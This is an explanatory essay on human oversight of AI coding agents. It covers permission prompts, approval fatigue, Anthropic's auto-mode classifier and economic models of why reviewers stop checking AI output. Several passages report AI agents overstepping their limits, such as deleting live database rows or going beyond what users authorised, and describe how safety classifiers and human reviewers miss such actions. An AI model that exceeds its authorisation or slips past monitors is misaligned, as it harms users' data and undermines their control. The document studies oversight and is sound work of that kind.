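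Dangerous requests do seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The automated check approves a larger share of actions than people do, yet it turned out to be much better at stopping dangerous commands. When Anthropic ran an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

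Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. This shows that they engage with plans, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore prompts, because even someone who gave both full attention would reject more plans than commands. A plan describes a whole approach in plain language, and a user may reject it just to get a different design. A single command often only carries out a plan the user has already accepted.

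Judging by their settings, many users have decided that answering permission prompts is not worth the trouble. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

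Users also affect the approval rate when they turn off prompts for familiar commands. The remaining requests should be less routine, so an attentive user should refuse more of them. Yet the published approval rate rose from 93% in March 2026 to 97% in August. Better models may have made fewer requests worth refusing, so the rise doesn't establish whether users were paying attention.

People can approve almost every request and still check the risky ones carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone would have to plant a dangerous request to test whether they notice it.

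### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, the same commands.

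The testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
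| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. By contrast, adding human reviewers to the best agent in the code review benchmark by Yang and colleagues raised the share of bugs found by about ten percentage points.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through that many prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue within the session can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since about five out of six did so even when the command came early.

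With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that no command could do real damage in a test environment. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the commands. A tester who earned a bonus for each dangerous command caught would also have more reason, though such bonuses cost more per catch as dangerous commands become rarer.

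The testers may also have done better in the experiment than they would at work. People often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In real use, a harmful command may look like a sensible step in the task.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and built the classifier. A high block rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a system that blocked everything would score 100%. The experiment's published results don't include the false alarm rate, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, gives the 0.4% mentioned above. It also reports that in a harder test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%, mostly because it wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. A user who reads the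 prompt is better placed to know whether she authorized it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that frequent prompts do not make people behave safely. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

An independent experiment found people far better at refusing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions.

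Several differences may explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were unauthorized, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a session. But Yan's unauthorized actions were milder, and some participants may have welcomed them. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only a fifth approved a public post saying the user was traveling.

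Dangerous requests are rare, so even good reviewers spend a lot of time for each one they stop. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who catches 13.6% of them will answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command stopped, which takes 16 hours at that speed. Someone who catches 59.6% will need almost four hours. That time could be worth spending if the command would have erased a company's customer records, but not if it would have destroyed an afternoon's work.

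### Watching instead of approving

If approving each step catches so little, a user who gives it up may not lose much, especially if she supervises the agent in some other way. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that experienced users do this. New users of Claude Code let it run without confirming any action (full auto-approve) in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. New users did so in about 5% of turns, the periods from when Claude starts working until it stops, and experienced users in about 9%.

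Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view, that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

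Part of the rise in interruptions could come from auto-approve itself, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse a step and can stop the agent only by interrupting it. But if the interruption rate in each mode stayed constant, going from 20% to 40% auto-approve would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if those rates were about 21% of turns with auto-approve and 1% without it. That gap is very large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within at least one mode.

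They may do so because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions actually fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

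In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, two thirds of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

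So experienced users still pay attention, but mainly to whether the agent is doing the right task. Watching works well for that, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may go wrong for many minutes. It works less well against a single command that deletes files in an instant. Many users also don't watch closely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

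### Automated checks become the default

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses the classifier, began as a research preview in March 2026. At first, Anthropic intended it mainly for people who were already skipping permission checks, and wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. In August, after the experiment with the testers, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

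In auto mode, Claude Code can read information and make edits within the project without a check. The classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review, which leaves final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

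This makes supervision less work. The user answers fewer prompts and can leave the agent alone for longer because it no longer stops to wait for her. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, though the keenest users of agents may have been the first to switch.

To find out whether auto mode also prevents harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

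These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to harm. Suppose the safety systems flag ten of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 0.63 cases of serious harm per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate despite its lower share. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might do so if, for example, they flag any session in which the classifier blocks an attempt.

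Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A person didn't necessarily see every command in manual sessions, because many users have broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison is still useful for judging the new default, which replaces manual approval as people practice it, but it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with someone who reads every request.

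Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode should leave them with fewer prompts to read, but Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people pay much closer attention when they see fewer prompts. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. They also reported feeling highly in control.

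A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated part of the computer, depends less on anyone's attention. Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside one cut prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A sandbox also limits the damage from an uncaught error (L in the earlier formula), so less checking is worth doing. But someone has to configure it correctly and make exceptions for tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer. Some of the supervision then moves from answering prompts to deciding in advance what the agent may access.

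## When a rational worker stops checking

People let an AI's mistakes through out of fatigue and habit, but they can also do so rationally. A worker who never tires and knows exactly how reliable the AI is may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort, even though her employer would want her to check. Huang and colleagues published a model of such a worker in March 2026. In the model, her employer can end up worse off than if she had no AI, even though she always acts rationally.

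A rational worker stops checking because an error hurts her less than it hurts her employer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains shallow code review the same way. Reading every change and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking approve, so a quick look becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described deliberately engaging less, while staying in control, when a task did not deserve more effort.

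### The worker's two choices

The worker picks q, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and e, her checking effort, which runs from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The table gives the other terms, with the paper's default values for a worker whose execution efficiency is 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_w | Worker's success rate by hand | 0.75 |
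| p_a | AI's success rate | 0.65 |
| β | Execution efficiency, which sets the cost of her own work | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of doing the task by hand, 5(1 − β) | 2.5 |
| α | Checking ability | 0 to 1 |
| φ(e) | Share of the AI's errors that effort e finds | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe) |
| v(e) | Cost of checking with effort e | e |
| Worker's stakes | Gain from success, loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| Employer's stakes | Gain from success, loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
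| ξ | Share of the worker's cost that the employer bears | 0.3 |

A task can succeed in three ways. The worker does it correctly by hand, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. The probability of success is therefore

P = (1 − q)p_w + q·p_a + q(1 − p_a)φ(e)p_w.

The default cost of running the AI is zero, so the expected cost to the worker is

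K = (1 − q)C + q[v(e) + (1 − p_a)φ(e)C].

If P is the success rate and K is the worker's effort, her payoff is 8P − 6(1 − P) − K, or 14P − 6 − K. The employer's payoff is 26P − 12 − 0.3K. She will put in one more unit of effort only if it raises the success rate by at least 7.1 percentage points (1/14). The employer would want her to do so for a rise of as little as 1.2 points (0.3/26).

When she delegates, the net value of checking to her is

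V(e) = (1 − p_a)(14p_w − C)φ(e) − v(e).

The first part is the chance that the AI has made an error, times the chance that she finds it, times what she gains by redoing a failed task. Huang and colleagues chose the default values to show how the model behaves, so the numbers have no units and aren't estimates for any real workplace.

### One worker at different levels of checking ability

Without AI, the worker's payoff is 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the employer's is 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If she delegates and checks nothing, her payoff rises by 1.1, to 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1, and the employer's falls by 1.85, to 26 × 0.65 − 12 = 4.9.

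For this worker, V(e) = 0.35 × (10.5 − 2.5) × φ(e) − e, which is 2.8φ(e) − e. She should increase her effort until the next bit of it finds just enough errors to pay for itself:

5.6α/(1 + 2αe)² = 1.

The left side is largest when e is zero, where it equals 5.6α. If α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even the first moment of checking isn't worth the effort, so she checks nothing.

At α = 1, the condition becomes (1 + 2e)² = 5.6, so e is about 0.68 and she finds about 58% of the AI's errors. The final success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or 80%. Her expected cost is 0.68 for checking plus 0.51 for rework, less than half the cost of doing the task by hand. Compared with having no AI, she gains about 2.0 and the employer gains about 1.7.

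| Checking ability | Effort | Errors found | Final success rate | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.37 | 0.59 | 31% | 73% | 1.36 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

The worker gains from the AI at every level of checking ability, but the employer gains only when that ability is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks, but not enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy. If she delegates, the employer would want her to put in maximum effort at any ability above about 0.03.

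*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a simpler condition for accepting AI advice unchecked, which matches this model's condition for someone who cannot check. A fully informed person accepts the advice if the AI's success rate falls below her own by no more than the cost of doing the task divided by her stakes. With the values above, the worker accepts an AI that is right at least 57% of the time (0.75 − 2.5/14). The same calculation for the employer gives 72% (0.75 − 0.75/26). The worker would therefore accept advice from an AI between those two figures, like the one in the example, when the employer would not.

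### Why small differences cause jumps

Each additional percentage point of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. If delegating one task in a hundred makes her better off, delegating all hundred gives her a hundred times the gain. She therefore delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability or the AI's quality can move her from one to the other.

For a faster worker, with efficiency 0.8, doing the work herself costs only 1. Delegating without checking would save her that 1 but lose her 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 through the AI's lower accuracy, so she delegates only if checking is worth at least 0.4 to her. Checking becomes worth that much when her checking ability reaches about 0.35. Just below that level she does everything by hand, and just above it she delegates everything, checks with an effort of 0.75 and finds 35% of the errors.

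At that point she is indifferent between the two ways of working, but the employer is not. A small improvement in her checking has lowered the final success rate from 75% to 74.1%, which leaves the employer about 0.2 worse off after counting the saved effort.

The loss is much larger when a worker switches to unchecked delegation. At an efficiency of 0.72, doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by 1.4, exactly as much as the AI's extra errors would. If she is slightly less efficient than this and her checking ability is below about 0.16, she delegates everything unchecked. The switch barely changes her own payoff but reduces the employer's from 7.1 to 4.9.

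Checking can also start or stop gradually. In the main example, with efficiency 0.5, effort rises smoothly from zero as ability passes 0.18, because the worker was already delegating. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which a little checking finds almost nothing, as when a developer has to set up a test environment before she can test anything. In that version, effort can jump from zero to a substantial level even though the worker was already delegating. In another version, delegation becomes harder to manage as the worker delegates more, and the switch from manual work becomes gradual.

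Workers with different abilities would stop checking at different times. He and colleagues measured a fall in human review over many months, and individual reviewers could have changed suddenly during that period, but the company-wide percentages don't show whether they did.

### How a better AI can lower the employer's return

Suppose the worker with efficiency 0.8 has a checking ability of only 0.1. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, she works by hand and the employer's payoff is 7.2. The company then buys a better AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. Checking still isn't worthwhile for her, but delegating now loses her only 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 through lower accuracy and saves her 1, so she delegates everything. Her payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, and the employer's falls to 26 × 0.70 − 12 = 6.2.

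The worker stops checking when the AI's success rate reaches about 68%, but the employer's payoff doesn't return to its earlier level until the rate reaches about 74%. Between those rates, the employer would have been better off keeping the worse AI.

The loss comes entirely from workers who stop doing the task themselves. With the default functions, a worker who already delegates becomes more valuable as the AI improves, even though she checks less. If her efficiency and checking ability are both 0.5, raising the AI's success rate from 65% to 70% cuts the share of errors she finds from 40% to 35%, but the final success rate rises from 76% to 78%.

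*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, describes a similar reversal in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 resumes each. Recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was about 85% accurate. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua had told the recruiters how good their AI was, so ignorance of its accuracy is a poor explanation. The result fits the model if the better AI led recruiters to stop forming their own judgments. If both groups had been delegating anyway, the group with the better AI should have done better under the model.

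### What the employer can do

Huang and colleagues first consider training. They find that if a point of checking ability takes as much training as a point of efficiency, improving checking is usually the easier way to bring a worker up to a required standard, though this depends on where she starts. Suppose the employer requires a payoff of 6.4 from the worker with efficiency 0.5. If her checking ability is 0.2, she needs to raise it only to about 0.32. If she cannot check at all, it takes less training to raise her efficiency from 0.5 to 0.72, because she then goes back to doing the task by hand.

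The employer can also give the worker a larger share of the benefit from success. A transfer of 1 per successful task makes a worker with efficiency 0.71 and no checking ability return to manual work, which raises the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 6.3. But the same transfer to the worker with efficiency 0.5 and perfect checking ability raises her final success rate by only half a percentage point and leaves the employer about 0.7 worse off.

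A third remedy is to pay for checking itself. With a payment of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker in the main example begins to check at an ability of 0.14 instead of 0.18. But the employer must be able to observe the effort, which may be difficult. *Looks Fine to Me* found that no single behavior consistently indicated good or bad oversight.

### Varied tasks, short deadlines and biased rework

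The basic model treats every task as equally difficult. In one extension, difficulty h runs from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate is 1 − 0.7h, and the worker's is 1 − 0.5h. Harder tasks also take more effort to do and to check. On average across all tasks, the employer still gains when some workers use AI and loses when others do.

The functions in this extension also imply that a worker may check least on the hardest tasks. With efficiency 0.5 and checking ability 0.3, she checks only when difficulty is between about 0.12 and 0.85. On easier tasks the AI is right more than 92% of the time, so checking would find few errors. On harder ones it is right less than about 40% of the time, but she still accepts its work unchecked because checking takes a lot of effort and her own attempt might also fail. This assumes she can't refuse the task, which would be the sensible choice if she could.

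A shortage of time has a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues limit the time available, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer have enough time, so they delegate it without checking.

The assumption about rework is probably more important. The model assumes that a worker who finds an error then does as well as if she had never seen the AI's answer. Evidence on AI advice makes this doubtful. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which unreliable advice made people about a third as accurate and twice as confident. The effect of advice on accuracy in that study was about the same whether or not anything was at stake. Participants may not have noticed that the advice was wrong, so the study doesn't directly test rework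 after someone finds an error.

If rework did suffer, the effect could be large. Suppose the worker in the main example succeeds 50% of the time, instead of 75%, when she redoes a failed task. Checking is then worthwhile only if her checking ability is at least about 0.32. Even at an ability of 1 she finds only 44% of the errors, and the employer's gain of 1.7 turns into a loss of about 0.1. By contrast, Huang and colleagues find that letting her reuse part of the AI's output, which cuts the cost of rework by 20%, changes almost nothing.

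The model also covers one worker at a time, with fixed abilities, so it leaves out the loss of skill that may come from delegating for years and any effect of one worker's choices on others. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that even when delegating suits each person, it can lower the standards everyone relies on.

### An illustration with one clinician

Huang and colleagues show how one could estimate the model's values from real records of clinicians diagnosing chest X-rays with and without AI. They count a diagnosis as correct only if it matches the experts' on all 14 conditions. Across 38 cases, one clinician was correct 44.7% of the time without AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone was correct 36.8% of the time. From these figures they infer that the clinician found 9.3% of the AI's errors, which gives a checking ability of 0.108, and that the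 best choice would be to work without AI.

The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct cases out of 38. The estimate of checking ability is therefore above zero only because of one case that the clinician with AI got right and the AI alone did not.

The time figures also depend on an adjustment. The clinician took longer with AI than without it, but Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent reading and entering results, which reduces the time with AI to 116.8 units, compared with 172.5 without it. They also exclude the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because the model does not include such mistakes. They present the exercise as a way of connecting data to the model rather than a test of it, and it offers little evidence that real workers behave as the model predicts.

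### Workers who misjudge the AI

So far the worker has known the AI's success rate, but in another extension she can be wrong about it. She chooses based on her belief, while the payoffs depend on the true rate. The worker with efficiency 0.8 and checking ability 0.1 should do the task by hand if the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If she believes the rate is 70%, she delegates without checking. Her own payoff then falls from 3.5 to 3.1, and the employer's falls by almost a third, from 7.2 to 4.9.

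An employer can benefit when a worker underestimates the AI. A worker with efficiency 0.65 and no checking ability would delegate if she knew the AI's true rate, but if she thinks it is 60%, she keeps working by hand. This leaves her 0.35 worse off and the employer about 2.1 better off. If the worker checks well, the same mistake can make both miss out on a gain.

A worker who knows the average error rate may still not know which outputs are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people in the baseline condition did not check an AI's wrong answers significantly more than its correct ones. Participants shown an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. Better signals of this kind would let a worker find more errors with the same effort, which the model could represent as a higher checking ability.

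Qi and Wang put mistaken beliefs at the center of a model published in August 2026. Their worker has a fixed amount of time, C, and reviews output from an AI on many projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀ and a review time t that she chooses. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a), where a measures its strength, and her review corrects a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t). The number of successful projects is

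R = (1 − e^(−a−t)) × C/(t + t₀).

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If she knows a, her best review time t satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(a+t), and falls to zero once a reaches ln(1 + t₀). As long as she knows a, a stronger AI always increases the number of successful projects.

For example, if C = 100 and t₀ = 1, the worker stops reviewing once she believes the AI succeeds at least half the time.

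| AI's true success rate | Rate she believes | Review time per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
| 21% | 21% | 0.80 | 56 | 36 |
| 21% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.80 | 56 | 43 |

The worker who overestimates the AI attempts the most projects but completes fewer than she would without it. If she keeps overestimating it to the same degree, a stronger AI can reduce her output for a while, because she cuts back on reviewing faster than the AI improves. Qi and Wang prove that this happens whenever the overestimate is large enough. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. In the last row, the worker who does so completes 43 projects instead of 50, still more than without AI.

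Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct such beliefs, because an AI's performance varies from task to task and new models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones. People also get one-sided feedback. Those who override the AI never find out whether it was right, and those who accept everything unchecked learn about an error only if it later causes trouble.

In this model, too, the employer wants more checking than the worker chooses, but here the reason is that the firm pays for the AI on every project and so prefers fewer projects with more review on each. Charging workers part of the AI's cost makes them review more carefully, but if the charge is too high, they stop using the AI. For a worker who badly overestimates the AI, giving it up can raise her real output.

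The firm could instead train workers on the AI's actual failure rates. This always helps the workers, and it always helps the firm if the workers have been overestimating the AI. But if they have been slightly too skeptical, the training can lower the firm's profit, because they had been checking about as much as the firm wanted.

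## Why paying people to check gets dearer as AI improves

An employer can pay people directly for checking only if it can see how carefully they check. Often it sees only the results, and when an AI rarely makes mistakes, the results are nearly always good whether or not anyone has checked them. A reward for good results then has to be very large to get anyone to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, organizations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human oversight as AI becomes more reliable.

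### The bonus that makes checking worthwhile

Suppose checking an item costs a worker $1 in time and effort and finds 80% of errors, which she corrects at no further cost. Let e now stand for the AI's error rate, and let the employer pay a bonus b for each correct result. If she approves everything unread, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − e. If she checks, the probability is 1 − 0.2e. Checking raises her expected bonus by 0.8eb, so it is worth her while only if

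0.8eb ≥ 1, or b ≥ 1/(0.8e).

The bonus must be at least $12.50 when the AI gets 10% of items wrong, $125 at 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%, although checking takes the same effort each time. Most of this money goes to workers for results the AI would have got right anyway. At a 1% error rate, a worker who never checks still earns an average of $123.75 per item.

Charging workers for mistakes would be much cheaper. If the employer pays $1.25 per item and deducts $125 for each error that gets through, the worker has the same reason to check. When she checks, she loses an average of $0.25 per item in deductions and keeps $1, which covers her cost of checking. At an error rate of 0.1%, $1.25 per item is still enough, but the deduction has to be $1,250, which is the pay for 1,000 items. The paradox therefore depends on a limit to how much an employer can take back from a worker.

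Other work has this problem too. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so she needs higher pay to make working hard worthwhile.

### Delay, dropping the checker, or a worse AI

Bastani and Cachon describe three ways a rational employer might respond. It can limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The table gives the expected cost per item, including pay and uncorrected errors, assuming each such error costs the employer $10,000.

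| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | Checker on a per-item bonus | No checker | Checker paid $1 for visible effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $212 | $1,000 | $201 |
| 2.5% | $50 | $100 | $250 | $51 |
| 1.25% | $100 | $125 | $125 | $26 |
| 1% | $125 | $145 | $100 | $21 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,252 | $10 | $3 |

Dropping the checker is cheaper once the error rate falls below 1.25%. But an employer that pays by results would rather have an AI that errs on 2.5% of items than one that errs on 1.25%, because halving the error rate raises the cost from $100 to $125. The cost falls below $100 only when the error rate is below 1%. With $1 million at stake per error, the same reversal happens between 0.25% and 0.1%. If error rates halved every year, an employer would be in this range for about 16 months.

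Delaying adoption of the AI makes sense if manual work is cheap enough. If manual work costs $90 per item, including the cost of its errors, the employer does best to wait until the AI's error rate falls to 0.9%, and then to use it without a checker. If the employer could observe a checker's effort and pay for it, adopting the AI would save money once its error rate fell to about 4.5%.

Other models give similar results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2020 model in which workers put less effort into gathering information if an AI often makes the decision. An organization may then do best to leave decisions to people, or even to invest less in the AI's reliability. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by Siderius and colleagues in which the most profitable level of pay can both rise and fall as AI improves. The same happens in the example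 above, where the bonus rises to $100 and then drops to zero when the checker is no longer used.

Some employers can't legally drop the reviewer, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Naito 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). An employer that must have a reviewer but doesn't want to pay for her attention may end up with one who approves everything.

### Why predictable failures are cheaper to supervise

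Suppose an AI gets 1% of all items wrong, but all the errors fall in an easily recognized tenth of the items, such as invoices in a foreign currency. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a bonus of $12.50 on those items is enough, and nobody needs to check the rest. Averaged over all items, expected pay falls from about $125 to about $1.23, because the worker makes a tenth as many checks and each check costs the employer a tenth as much.

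Bastani and Cachon therefore advise preferring an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over one that is equally reliable at everything. This advice may be hard to follow with general-purpose models. Naito observes that someone reading a thermometer knows what kind of statement to expect, whereas a reviewer of AI-written text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion. This sorting takes time even if the text is nearly always right.

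### The general result and its limits

Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate bonuses have the same problem. In their model, the employer can observe whether results are correct but not how much effort the worker makes, and pay cannot be negative. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, expected pay must be at least C/e, where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. For any other rule that rewards accuracy, the minimum for a risk-neutral worker is proportional to log(1/e). Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers' answers.

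Both minimums grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, but the second grows far more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, C/e increases a hundredfold, while log(1/e) only triples.

The general theorem is also narrow, because its proof requires a single pay rule to keep the worker checking at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do much better. Suppose the rate is 1% and the employer pays $221 for each batch of 100 items with no errors. A batch is perfect 82% of the time if the worker checks every item and 37% of the time if she checks none, so checking raises her expected bonus by about $100, just enough to cover her effort. Expected pay is $1.81 per item instead of $125, which would remove the reversal in the table. At an error rate of 0.1%, batches of 1,000 items cost almost the same per item.

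Under such a contract, the employer must find out whether every item in a batch was right, and a careful worker earns nothing for almost one batch in five. The contract also has to change whenever the AI does. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the employer keeps the batches of 100, checking raises the chance of a perfect batch only from 90% to 98%, which is worth about $17 to the worker, so she stops checking.

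### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The employer secretly replaces a share ρ of the AI's outputs with wrong ones whose correct answers it already knows, and pays the worker a bonus b for each one she corrects. In the running example, she will check the outputs when 0.8ρb ≥ 1, so if 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 is enough.

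A worker who checks everything then earns an average of $1 per item, which covers her effort, and one who checks nothing earns no bonus. If each planted error costs $10 to prepare, the employer spends about $1.58 per real item, however reliable the AI is. Many data-labeling companies already use test questions with known answers, but a worker can pass these by copying the AI if the AI also gets them right.

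To plant errors, the employer must either control what the AI shows the worker or have a stock of the AI's past mistakes. Yin and colleagues consider real past mistakes harder to recognize as planted, because they look like any other AI output, but invented ones easier to produce in large numbers. If workers can tell which errors are planted, they can check only those. It does less damage if workers merely suspect that some items are planted, as long as they are never certain that an item is genuine.

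In tests on survey and protein data, the method cost about 70–80% less than the alternatives for the same statistical precision. But part of the saving came from choosing better items to label. The tests also assumed that workers respond exactly as the model predicts, so they do not show how real people would behave.

Planting errors is probably easiest in data labeling, where items are short and separate. A company that planted bugs in pull requests would have to make sure none reached customers. Anthropic has already planted commands in permission prompts to measure attention, and an employer could do the same to reward it.

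### Workers who care about quality or fear dismissal

So far the worker has cared only about money and effort. Suppose that preventing an error is also worth $50 to her. She will then check without a bonus until the error rate falls to 2.5%, but she needs a bonus of $75 at 1% and $1,200 at 0.1%. If she instead gets $1 worth of satisfaction from checking each item properly, she needs no bonus at any error rate. Bastani and Cachon's conclusion that professional norms alone are not enough therefore holds for people who care about results, but not necessarily for those who care about the checking itself.

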